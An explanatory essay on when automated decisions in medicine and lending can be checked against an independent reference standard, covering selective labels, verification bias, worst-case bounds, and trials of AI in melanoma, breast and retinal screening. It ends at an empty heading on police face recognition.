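# Independent verification of automated decisions: when a decision can be checked against an outside standard and when it cannot

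## What it takes to check an automated decision

An automated decision is one made by an algorithm, or by a person who relies largely on an algorithm's output. Doctors, judges, banks, police forces and employers all use such outputs. Verifying a decision independently means comparing it with a fact that someone has established without the algorithm's help. That fact, or the test that reveals it, is the *reference standard*. A laboratory can routinely supply a reference standard for some outputs, while nobody can obtain one for others, and the difference has little to do with how good the algorithm is.

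In a skin clinic, software classifies a photograph of a mole as melanoma, a form of skin cancer. A doctor performs a biopsy, removing some or all of the mole, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. The clinic then knows whether the software was right. In a bank, software rates an applicant as too great a risk, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank and the applicant would agree that a repayment record would settle whether the applicant would have repaid, but because the bank never lent the money, no such record will ever exist.

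### Robbins's sorting of outputs

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2025) made a similar distinction for the outputs of AI systems in general. An output is verifiable if a third party can confirm or refute it. Anyone can look at a picture that an algorithm has labelled "cat" and see whether there is a cat in it, and a biopsy can check an algorithm's assessment of the mole. A forecast that a user will click on an advertisement is also verifiable, since the user either clicks or doesn't. The label "beautiful" is not, because reasonable people disagree about beauty and no test would settle the disagreement.

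Robbins also counts moves in a game as verifiable, in this case because the game has a clear winner. His example is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The estimated chance of anyone playing that move was 1 in 10,000, and onlookers thought it strange or bad until the rest of the game showed its value. A win is weak evidence that any single move was good, since players can win despite blunders, and Robbins writes only that one can "somewhat" evaluate a move this way. Results over many games are a very good check on the player. Outside games, judging a decision by its outcome mostly fails. A person who gets a job after an interview has "won", but so much else affected the result that nobody can tell whether the suit and tie helped.

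Robbins classes as non-verifiable what he calls "ideals", outputs that pick out the best of something, such as the best candidate for a job, where the people choosing may reasonably disagree about what "best" means. He also includes generated text and images. Someone can verify the assertions in a generated text, but a text whose assertions are all true may still be bad, and whether it is good depends on what the user wanted it for. This last category looks too broad, because a computer program can also be generated text, and one can run it to see whether it does what it should.

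The refused loan does not fit this scheme well. Robbins discusses it together with the ideals, as a case in which a user has no independent way to verify the output. That is true, but for a different reason. The job candidate case has no agreed fact to look for, whereas the loan case has one, repayment, which the refusal prevented. The distinction matters in practice because better data can sometimes help with a missing fact but not with a missing agreement.

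A second gap is that some decisions that could be checked are not. Robbins argues that a doctor will "most certainly" follow up a suspected cancer with a biopsy, which is a reasonable claim about a mole that the software flags. A biopsy could equally verify the software's decision to clear a mole, but the patient usually goes home without one.

### Four questions

Both gaps close if one asks about the check in more detail. Four questions do most of the work, and they apply to any of the cases in the sections that follow:

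1. Is there a fact that all sides would accept as the standard?
2. Can someone find it out without relying on the system?
3. Does someone find it out whichever decision is taken?
4. Does the answer come in time to undo the harm?

Medical researchers have long asked similar questions. Reviewers who grade studies of diagnostic tests use a checklist named QUADAS-2. Its questions, as reproduced in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, include whether the reference standard is likely to classify the condition correctly, whether the people interpreting it knew the result of the test under study, and whether every patient received the reference standard. (A successor, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol.) The checklist also covers the interval between the test and the standard, because a disease can change between two examinations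 and distort the comparison, whereas the question about time in the list above concerns the patient or the borrower.

Checking a decision requires a fact that people accept as the standard, but that fact need not be infallible. Doctors treat the biopsy as the standard for diagnosing melanoma because they have nothing better, even though pathologists can disagree about what it shows. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) sent digital slides of 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals to eight expert pathologists, who classified each as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, benign mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For non-invasive melanoma, the earliest stage, all eight agreed on only 10 of 73 cases. The panel also disagreed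 with the original hospital diagnosis in 14.9% of cases, so an algorithm that matched the panel perfectly would still have looked wrong on about one lesion in seven if scored against the hospital's diagnosis. Part of the measured error of any mole-checking software therefore comes from the pathologists' diagnoses.

**Independence.** An *independent check* is one whose errors do not come from the system under test or from knowing its output. A pathologist who reads "software suspects melanoma" on the request form may judge a borderline slide differently, and the software's measured accuracy then partly reflects its own influence. Withholding the output from the pathologist prevents this. Study reports often omit what the pathologists knew. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that had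 collected their cases as they arose in clinics. The reports of nine did not state whether the pathologists knew the dermatologists' diagnoses, as they typically do in ordinary practice.

**A check on both decisions.** The loan decision fails this requirement completely, and the mole decision partly fails it. In the 11 melanoma studies, tissue examination confirmed the suspected melanomas, but for benign lesions some researchers relied on tissue, some on later follow-up and some on expert consensus. Checks in routine care are even less consistent. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that an algorithm named DERM assessed for a hospital department in North West England. Dermatologists reviewed the images in 311 cases where the algorithm had offered a diagnosis, and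 discharged 231 of them. Of the remaining 80, 35 led to a biopsy, and four of those biopsies found a cancer that the algorithm had classed as benign. The study cannot show how many of the 231 were cancers, because no pathologist examined their tissue.

**Time.** A melanoma grows more likely to spread as it thickens. A biopsy of a flagged mole comes early enough to be useful, but if the software wrongly clears a melanoma, the error may be discovered only when the melanoma grows. Earnshaw and colleagues found three cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma, among lesions that DERM had labelled as probable actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin. Those patients saw a dermatologist anyway, but a clinic that put such patches at the back of the queue would have learned of the errors after a significant delay. In the loan example, the lender learns of a wrong acceptance when the borrower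 defaults and the money is already gone, and never learns of a wrong refusal.

### Two possible outcomes, one of which happens

Statisticians have a notation for what the refused loan lacks. Let *Y*(1) stand for the outcome for a given person if the decision is to accept, and *Y*(0) for the outcome for the same person if the decision is to refuse. Let *D* be the decision actually taken, 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. The outcome that anyone can observe is then

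*Y* = *D* × *Y*(1) + (1 − *D*) × *Y*(0).

Since *D* is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms always vanishes. The outcome in the vanished term is the *counterfactual outcome*: what would have happened to the same person under the decision that nobody took. In lending, set *Y*(1) = 1 if the borrower would default and 0 if the borrower would repay. *Y*(0) is then of no interest, because a person without a loan cannot default on it, and everything turns on *Y*(1), which the bank learns only for the people it accepts. (Some authors number the decisions the other way round. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes 0 for a loan granted.)

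In medicine both outcomes often matter, since a patient may do well or badly with a treatment and also without it. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that a randomized trial does not reveal both outcomes for any individual. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but each patient still receives one treatment and shows one outcome.

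Using this notation means assuming that a person's outcome depends only on the decision made about them. D'Amour explains that the outcome must therefore not change according to whether a person or a machine made the decision, or according to what happened to other applicants. This seems reasonable for a single loan, but less obviously so if a bank changes its policy for a whole town at once.

For the mole diagnosis, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the same, because the tissue is cancerous or benign on the day of the photograph whatever the software's output. A clinic can therefore check a cleared mole with a biopsy, whereas a bank can directly check a refusal only by lending the money, which reverses the refusal.

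*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this kind of gap in the data its name in machine learning. A "label" is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns from or is tested against. *Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for people who received one of the possible decisions. In the paper's example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge has released the defendant. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates two versions of the problem. In one, the outcome exists for everybody but is hidden for some, such as whether a cleared mole is cancerous. In the other, the outcome never occurs for the people refused. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) makes a related distinction between unknown labels, which more evidence could supply, and unknowable ones.

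Medical statisticians encountered the hidden version much earlier as *verification bias*, the error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when only some of the people tested receive the reference standard. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and treats the two problems as closely related.

### Checking one decision and checking many

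So far the question has been whether one output was right. Regulators, hospitals and banks more often want to know a system's error rate, which can sometimes be studied even when individual decisions can't be checked. For example, nobody can know whether a particular applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it, but it may still be possible to learn something about repayment among refused applicants as a group.

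Automated decisions are simplest to check when every case receives the reference standard. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*. They set the score above which a lesion would count as suspicious, then ran an open-source algorithm on 603 lesions from 435 patients in New York and New Jersey. Doctors then biopsied every lesion, including those the algorithm cleared, and the pathologists did not know the algorithm's scores.

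| | Melanoma on biopsy | Not melanoma on biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged the lesion | 92 | 318 | 410 |
| Algorithm cleared the lesion | 3 | 190 | 193 |
| Total | 95 | 508 | 603 |
| Share the algorithm got right | 92/95 = 96.8% (sensitivity) | 190/508 = 37.4% (specificity) | |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Here, both are measured by lesion rather than by person. Lowering the score at which the algorithm flags a lesion would catch more melanomas but also raise more false alarms, and the researchers had deliberately set it low. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that, at that setting, about six in ten of the harmless lesions got a positive result.

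The *AUROC* does not depend on the cutoff score. It is the chance that the algorithm ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and anything lower means the algorithm usually ranks the negative case higher. Marchetti and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.857. Their 95 melanomas and 508 other lesions make 48,260 pairs, and in roughly 41,400 of them the melanoma had the higher score. The dermatologists' risk estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's output, had an AUROC of 0.780.

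If the doctors had biopsied only the lesions the algorithm flagged, the second row of the table would have been missing, including the three missed melanomas. Sensitivity calculated from the biopsies alone would have been 92 out of 92, and specificity would have been zero, since every harmless lesion with a biopsy would have been a false alarm. Neither figure would have measured the algorithm's actual accuracy. This is the most extreme form of verification bias. A mild form remains even in the real study, because all 603 lesions were ones that a dermatologist already considered worth a biopsy. The study did not examine how the algorithm does on moles that no dermatologist would have picked out. It also included no biopsied lesions from patients with the two darkest of the six standard skin types.

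### The worst-case bound

When some outcomes are missing from the table and can't be recovered, it is still possible to calculate, without guesswork, the range that the overall rate must fall in. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The bank accepts 800, and 120 of them (15%) fail to repay. If the bank had accepted everyone, between 12% and 32% of the 1,000 would have failed to repay, depending on whether none or all of the 200 rejected applicants failed.

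The answer is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

failure rate among all = (0.80 × 0.15) + (0.20 × *u*),

where *u* is the failure rate that the 200 refused applicants would have had. The first product is 0.12. About *u* the bank's records contain no information, except that it cannot be less than 0 or more than 1. If every refused applicant would have repaid, the overall rate is 12%. If every one would have defaulted, it is 32%. The truth lies somewhere from 12% to 32%, and the width of that range, 20 percentage points, is exactly the share of people refused. Econometricians describe the two ends as *worst-case bounds*, because, as Molinari's survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, they assume nothing and so give the widest range that fits the data.

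A bigger sample does not narrow the range. With 10,000 applicants, 8,000 acceptances and 1,200 failures, it is still 12% to 32%. Dominitz and Manski rightly emphasize that sampling error shrinks as records accumulate, but this uncertainty remains until someone adds a different kind of data or an assumption. The range for the whole pool can also be more reassuring than it should be. For the original 200 refused applicants, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the bank's records cannot show whether any of its refusals were right.

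The usual solution is to assume that the outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that refused applicants would have failed at the same rate as accepted ones who look similar on paper. In the example, nothing on paper distinguishes the applicants, so *u* and the overall rate both become 15%, and a single number replaces the range. But the bank refused these people because it thought them riskier, and the assumption is false if its officers have any skill at judging risk. Dominitz and Manski class the habit of making it anyway as "conventional certitude", a belief that researchers accept because other researchers do.

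Even limited assumptions can narrow the range. If we assume only that refused applicants would have failed at least as often as accepted ones, the range becomes 15% to 32%. If we also assume that they would have failed at most three times as often, it becomes 15% to 21%. Each assumption makes the range more precise, but someone has to defend it on grounds outside the data, and a sceptic can reject it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) therefore recommends starting with the no-assumption range, because it is the most credible.

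The range may also be nearly useless, which is the standing complaint against it. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) records that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative. The problem is worst when comparing two treatments with a yes-or-no outcome. Each patient's outcome is then missing for one of the treatments, and the bounds on the average difference are always 1 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. That range can never exclude zero, so it cannot show whether the treatment helps or harms without further assumptions. The range can be much narrower in lending, where outcomes are missing only for refused applicants. If a bank refuses 5% of its applicants, the range is only five percentage points wide.

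The range is still a problem when a bank wants to replace its loan officers with an algorithm. D'Amour met this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The records showed whether the algorithm was right to refuse a loan that the officers had made, but there were no records for applicants whom only the algorithm would have accepted. Suppose, in the example above, that a new algorithm would have turned down 100 of the 800 accepted applicants, and that 50 of those 100 defaulted. Half of those refusals would have been mistakes, but the default rate among the remaining 700 would drop from 15% to 10%. If the algorithm would also have accepted 50 of the 200 people whom the officers refused, its pool would be 750 people. Of the 700 with records, 70 defaulted, and the other 50 have no records. The algorithm's failure rate is therefore somewhere between 70 in 750 (9.3%) and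 120 in 750 (16%), compared with 15% for the officers.

So the bank cannot tell from its files whether the algorithm would lower its default rate, even though its existing records favour the algorithm on balance. A test that leaves out the 50 people without records will give an error rate of 10%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that such benchmarks measure error among the people whom earlier decisions let through.

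## Breast cancer screening: biopsy for the women recalled, time for the rest

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women to have mammograms, X-rays of the breast, to find tumours before they cause symptoms. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74, most of them every 18 to 24 months. About two in every hundred come back for more tests, which usually settle whether they have cancer. The rest receive an all-clear, and the main way to check it is to wait and see whether a cancer appears.

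### From the X-ray to the all-clear

Two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram in Sweden, but breast radiologists are in short supply. A large Swedish trial named MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a different routine, in which software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist then read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains, but the radiologists decided whom to recall.

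A recalled woman has further imaging and, if something still looks suspicious, a needle biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports figures for the first 80,033 women in MASAI. With AI support, radiologists recalled 22 women in every thousand, and about six of them had cancer. The other 16 had a worrying wait, but the further tests corrected the error.

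A flag from the software leads to a biopsy only if a radiologist also finds the images suspicious, so a woman with a score of 10 goes home if both radiologists see nothing. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study that added a further review for women the software had flagged but the radiologists had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers examined the images with the software's marks visible. Their opinion was not an independent check because they knew what the software had found, but a biopsy could provide one for the women they recalled.

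Women who get the all-clear do not have a biopsy. The programme learns about them from *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

An interval cancer does not prove that anyone made a mistake. The tumour may have been overlooked, but it may also have been invisible on the mammogram or have grown after the screening. Radiologists can re-examine the old images to distinguish these cases. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this for 429 women in southern Sweden. Two radiologists sorted the earlier mammograms into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives.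 Hindsight is a problem because a faint shadow looks more suspicious to someone who knows that a cancer followed.

Waiting also misses some errors. If a radiologist overlooks a slow tumour that causes no symptoms for two years, the all-clear counts as correct. When a cancer does appear between screenings, the woman learns of it late, and the delay matters because these interval cancers are typically more aggressive than those found at screening.

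### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. The figures below come from Sánchez, Lund University and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

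| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers narrowly met their goal of showing that AI support did not raise the rate by 20% or more. Lund University announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the interval cancer result alone does not establish that. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

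To calculate sensitivity, somebody has to count the cancers that screening didn't find. The trial used interval cancers for this:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 of 420 cancers with AI (80.5%) and about 262 of 355 without it (73.8%). Like sensitivity, specificity depends on follow-up, because a woman counts as healthy if no cancer comes to light during that time.

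The reference standard was therefore further tests and biopsy for the women recalled, and time for those cleared. Methodologists call this *differential verification*. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it inflates both sensitivity and specificity when the people who test positive get the better standard. Tumours that caused no symptoms in the cleared women are missing from the denominator for sensitivity, so both sensitivities in MASAI are probably too high.

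Because women were randomly assigned to reading with or without AI support, the two groups should have started with about the same number of undiagnosed cancers per thousand, even though nobody knows that number. A difference in age or family history is therefore unlikely to explain why 6.4 cancers per thousand women were found with AI and 5.0 without it. This comparison doesn't depend on interval cancers, because it uses only the cancers found at screening.

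By the same reasoning, there is a problem with the sensitivity figures. Screening and interval cancers together totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. Part of the difference is probably tumours that the standard group also had, but that its radiologists missed and that did not come to light in the two-year wait. If the standard group had as many cancers as the AI group, its radiologists found about 63% of them, not 74%. Alternatively, AI-supported reading may have picked up tumours that would never have caused trouble, which the trial's sensitivity figures count as successes.

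It is also unclear whether other programmes would see a 29% rise in detection. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, a prospective study found a rise of 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled three prospective studies, including these two, and found an average rise of 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The review advises against using that average because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

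### Correcting for the missing checks

A clinic that wants to know how many cancers it misses could avoid the two-year wait by testing some of the women it has cleared, but its calculation must then account for the cleared women it didn't test. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, recalls 300 and finds 60 cancers among them. It then picks 970 of the other 9,700 women at random, examines them thoroughly and finds two more cancers.

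| | Cancer | No cancer | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 240 | 0 | 300 |
| Cleared | 2 | 968 | 8,730 | 9,700 |

Calculating sensitivity only from the women whose true condition the clinic knows overstates it, an error called verification bias. These women had 62 cancers, of which screening found 60, so sensitivity appears to be 60/62, or 97%. But the clinic checked every recalled woman and only one in ten of the others, so cancers that screening missed were much less likely to be counted.

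The correction for this is to count each woman in the random sample as ten cleared women. The two cancers then become 20 and the total becomes 80, so sensitivity falls to 60/80, or 75%. Specificity rises from 968/1,208 (80%) among the women checked to 9,680/9,920 (98%) after correction.

Begg and Greenes's 1983 paper gives the general version. Let *T* be 1 if the clinic recalls a woman and 0 if it clears her. Let *D* be 1 if she has cancer and 0 if not, and let *V* be 1 if she receives the reference standard. Sensitivity is the probability of recall given cancer, and Bayes' theorem turns it round:

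P(*T*=1 | *D*=1) = P(*D*=1 | *T*=1) P(*T*=1) / [P(*D*=1 | *T*=1) P(*T*=1) + P(*D*=1 | *T*=0) P(*T*=0)].

The clinic knows P(*T*=1) and P(*T*=0), because it knows whom it recalled. In the example they are 0.03 and 0.97. It does not know the cancer rate among all cleared women, P(*D*=1 | *T*=0), only the rate among those it checked, P(*D*=1 | *T*=0, *V*=1). Begg and Greenes put the second in place of the first, and do the same for recalled women if some of them went unchecked. With the numbers above:

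sensitivity = (0.20 × 0.03) / (0.20 × 0.03 + 2/970 × 0.97) = 0.006/0.008 = 75%.

The substitution is valid only if, among women with the same screening result, those who were checked had the same cancer rate as those who weren't. In lending, this missing-at-random assumption was hard to believe, but here the clinic can make it true by choosing the 970 at random.

If the women are not chosen by lottery, the estimated sensitivity can be far from the true value. Suppose the 970 had volunteered, and their cancer rate was twice that of the other 8,730 cleared women because more of them had noticed a lump. There would then be nine cancers among the 8,730, and the true sensitivity would be 60/71, or 85%. If the volunteers were unusually healthy and had half the others' rate, it would be 60/98, or 61%. The clinic's table would be the same in both cases, so the clinic could not use it to tell which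 figure was right.

If the choice of whom to check depended on something in the records, such as age, the clinic can make the correction separately for each age group. This won't work if the choice depended on something nobody wrote down. Arifin and Yusof (2025) describe an extension for such cases in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. The analyst states a plausible range for how much more likely people with the disease were to be checked, and gets a range for sensitivity. Models trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test have the same gap in their data.

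The correction also fails if nobody checks the people who tested negative, because there is then no rate to substitute. This almost happened in a prostate cancer study. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed 403 men who had each had three screening tests. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because a separate computer program had found something on his scan. The rate for all 221 therefore had to be estimated from one man who had not been picked at random. Day and colleagues recommend giving the reference standard to a random sample of people with negative results.

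A good screening test misses few cancers, so even a random sample may contain very few of them. If the clinic in the example had found one cancer among the 970 women instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 86%, and if it had found three, 67%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, showed the same instability in an invented study of 500 patients, and argued that no sound method should give such different answers when one patient's result changes. Their objection applies to reporting the corrected figure as though it were precise, not to the correction itself, which is right on average.

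*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty when researchers check all the positives and a random sample of the negatives. With the clinic's figures, the formulas give a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 45% to 92%. If the clinic checked half of the cleared women and found ten cancers, the interval would narrow to between 66% and 82%, but this would require 4,850 thorough examinations.

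Doctors cannot do a biopsy without a suspicious spot to put the needle into, so the most likely substitute is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which detects more early breast cancers than mammography does. In a Dutch trial of women with very dense breasts, those invited to have an MRI scan had half as many interval cancers as those not invited, which suggests the scans were finding tumours the mammograms had missed.

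### A trial that checked everyone

The problem disappears if every participant receives the reference standard whatever the algorithm's output. This is easier when the standard is a photograph. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and specialists can see the damage in photographs. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) used such photographs to test IDx-DR, software that diagnoses the condition without a doctor looking at the images.

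In 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices in the United States. Practice staff with four hours' training photographed each person's eyes, and the software reported whether it had detected more than mild disease. An expert photographer then used a different camera to take a second set of pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote. Neither the photographer nor the readers knew what the software had reported. The software's maker paid for the study, but an outside company kept the software locked until the data were final.

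Of the 819 people with usable results from both the software and the reference standard, 198 had the disease and 621 did not. The software flagged 173 of the 198 (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 (89.5%). The study's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The model adjusts the second figure, the specificity, because the study deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients partway through.

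Forty people still lacked a grade from the specialist centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40, which gave a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%. The worst case was still informative because so few grades were missing.

The trial also shows why the standard should have its own source of evidence. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, where experts judged the disease from the same photographs the software analysed. If a sign of disease lay outside the picture, both the experts and the software missed it, and the software's result was counted as correct. In the 2018 trial the experts could see more. This probably does not fully explain the ten-point drop in sensitivity, as Abràmoff and colleagues also point to less skilled photography for the software and a less selected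 group of patients.

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized to diagnose on its own. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, by the maker's count, more than 1,000 clinics have used it. In England, researchers ran a competitor, EyeArt, on 30,405 screening episodes and measured a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease serious enough to refer. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), most of them employees of the manufacturer, tested the AEYE-DS system on more than 1,200 patients in three studies, again with a specialist reading centre as the standard.

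Routine use doesn't include the second set of photographs. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that systems of this kind reach more patients by removing the clinician, which also removes the continual feedback. A clinic that buys the software sees what happens to the people the software refers, but for those it clears, the clinic is in much the same position as a breast screening programme.

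### When the experts disagree

The reference standards for eyes and breasts are fallible, as is the biopsy of a mole. In the eye trial, thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the specialist readers had recognized only six of these cases from the photographs. Earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of the disease that expert grading of photographs revealed. If the trial had used direct examination as its standard instead of photographs, many of the software's correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

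Breast biopsies are also hard to classify at the border between harmless and cancerous. Pathologists sort lesions into benign, atypical (the cells look abnormal but aren't cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The largest set of comparisons in *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a 2023 evidence review, involved 240 lesions and 115 pathologists. Overall agreement was 75.3%, and pathologists diagnosed atypical lesions as DCIS 17.1% of the time. Clear-cut cases are easier to classify. In six studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, pathologists mistook between 0% and 3.2% of benign lesions for DCIS.

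Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an experiment in which pathologists re-read their own cases after six months and repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypical lesions. In ordinary practice, a second review before surgery found discrepancies in 403 of 4,950 biopsies, about 8%.

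A panel can settle on a diagnosis by majority vote, but the majority may be wrong about the tissue. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* compared how expert breast pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland read samples chosen to be difficult, but did not try to decide who was right.

When a disease is rare, even small errors in the standard can badly distort the measured sensitivity of screening. In the earlier example, the clinic examined 970 cleared women and found two cancers. If the examination had also wrongly reported cancer in 0.2% of the healthy women, the clinic would have counted about four cancers, scaled them up to 40 and calculated a sensitivity of 60/100 (60%) instead of 60/80 (75%), even though the screening was no worse. A clinic would therefore want a biopsy to confirm anything that an MRI scan found.

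Errors in the standard can also change whether AI appears to help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people graded 50 images with and without AI assistance. Measured against the images' original labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. When the researchers replaced those labels with ones from independent radiologists, the accuracy of the same answers was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, so the gain was about half as large. The main analysis could no longer distinguish the benefit from chance, although a secondary one still found a small effect.

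### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Even if the pathologist is right that the woman has cancer, she may have been better off without the mammogram. Some tumours grow so slowly, or appear so late in life, that the woman would have died of something else without ever learning of them. Finding such a tumour is called *overdiagnosis*, and it usually leads to treatment she didn't need.

A biopsy cannot identify the women who were overdiagnosed, because it shows that cancer is present today, while overdiagnosis depends on what would have happened without screening. Once a surgeon has removed the tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have spread, much as a lender who refuses a loan cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

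The question is most pressing for DCIS, which accounts for about a quarter of the breast cancers detected in countries with screening programmes. Some cases become invasive and others never do. In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) simulated the lives of Dutch women. They ran each simulated life twice, once with screening every two years and once without, to compare two outcomes that can't both be observed in a real woman. They estimated that about 20% of the DCIS in the screened population was overdiagnosed (uncertainty range 13% to 30%), or 38 cases for every 100,000 women screened.

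The simulation's estimate depends on assumptions about how DCIS behaves, which are hard to test because doctors nearly always treat it. The estimate ranged from 9% to 28% depending on the assumed rate at which DCIS disappears by itself. Five American models using the same definition of overdiagnosis produced estimates from 34% to 72%.

Definitions matter even more. Poelhekken and colleagues got estimates ranging from 18% to 94% from their own model by changing what they counted. Their preferred definition allows for some DCIS that, left alone, would have become invasive cancer and been diagnosed at that stage. Leaving those cases out raises the estimate from 20% to 56%, because it makes the women without screening look healthier than they would have been. That is a good argument for the lower figure, but it is still an estimate for DCIS alone, not for breast cancer as a whole.

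Other researchers use historical rates to estimate what would have happened without screening. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, a Norwegian study, assumed that the rate of breast cancer would have stayed at its 1980–1985 level. If breast cancer has become more common since then for some other reason, this method will count part of the increase as overdiagnosis.

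AI-supported reading found about 76 extra cancers in MASAI. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), took them as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive tumours are more worrying than DCIS, but an overdiagnosed cancer would also be small and not have spread. Sánchez is more cautious, noting that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect of AI on both is unknown.

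Two years of follow-up is too short to tell whether AI-supported reading finds tumours earlier or leads to overdiagnosis. If it finds them earlier, the standard group should catch up as its tumours grow and doctors find them, whereas an excess that lasts for decades would point to overdiagnosis. In a second simulation, *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2026), the estimated overdiagnosis of DCIS fell from 27% after two years to 20% after 20, and only then levelled off. The two Swedish groups may not stay separate for that long, because many of the country's regions have already begun to use AI in screening, and women from the standard group who live there may have AI-supported readings at their next appointment.

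## Face recognition in police work: when the check repeats the error

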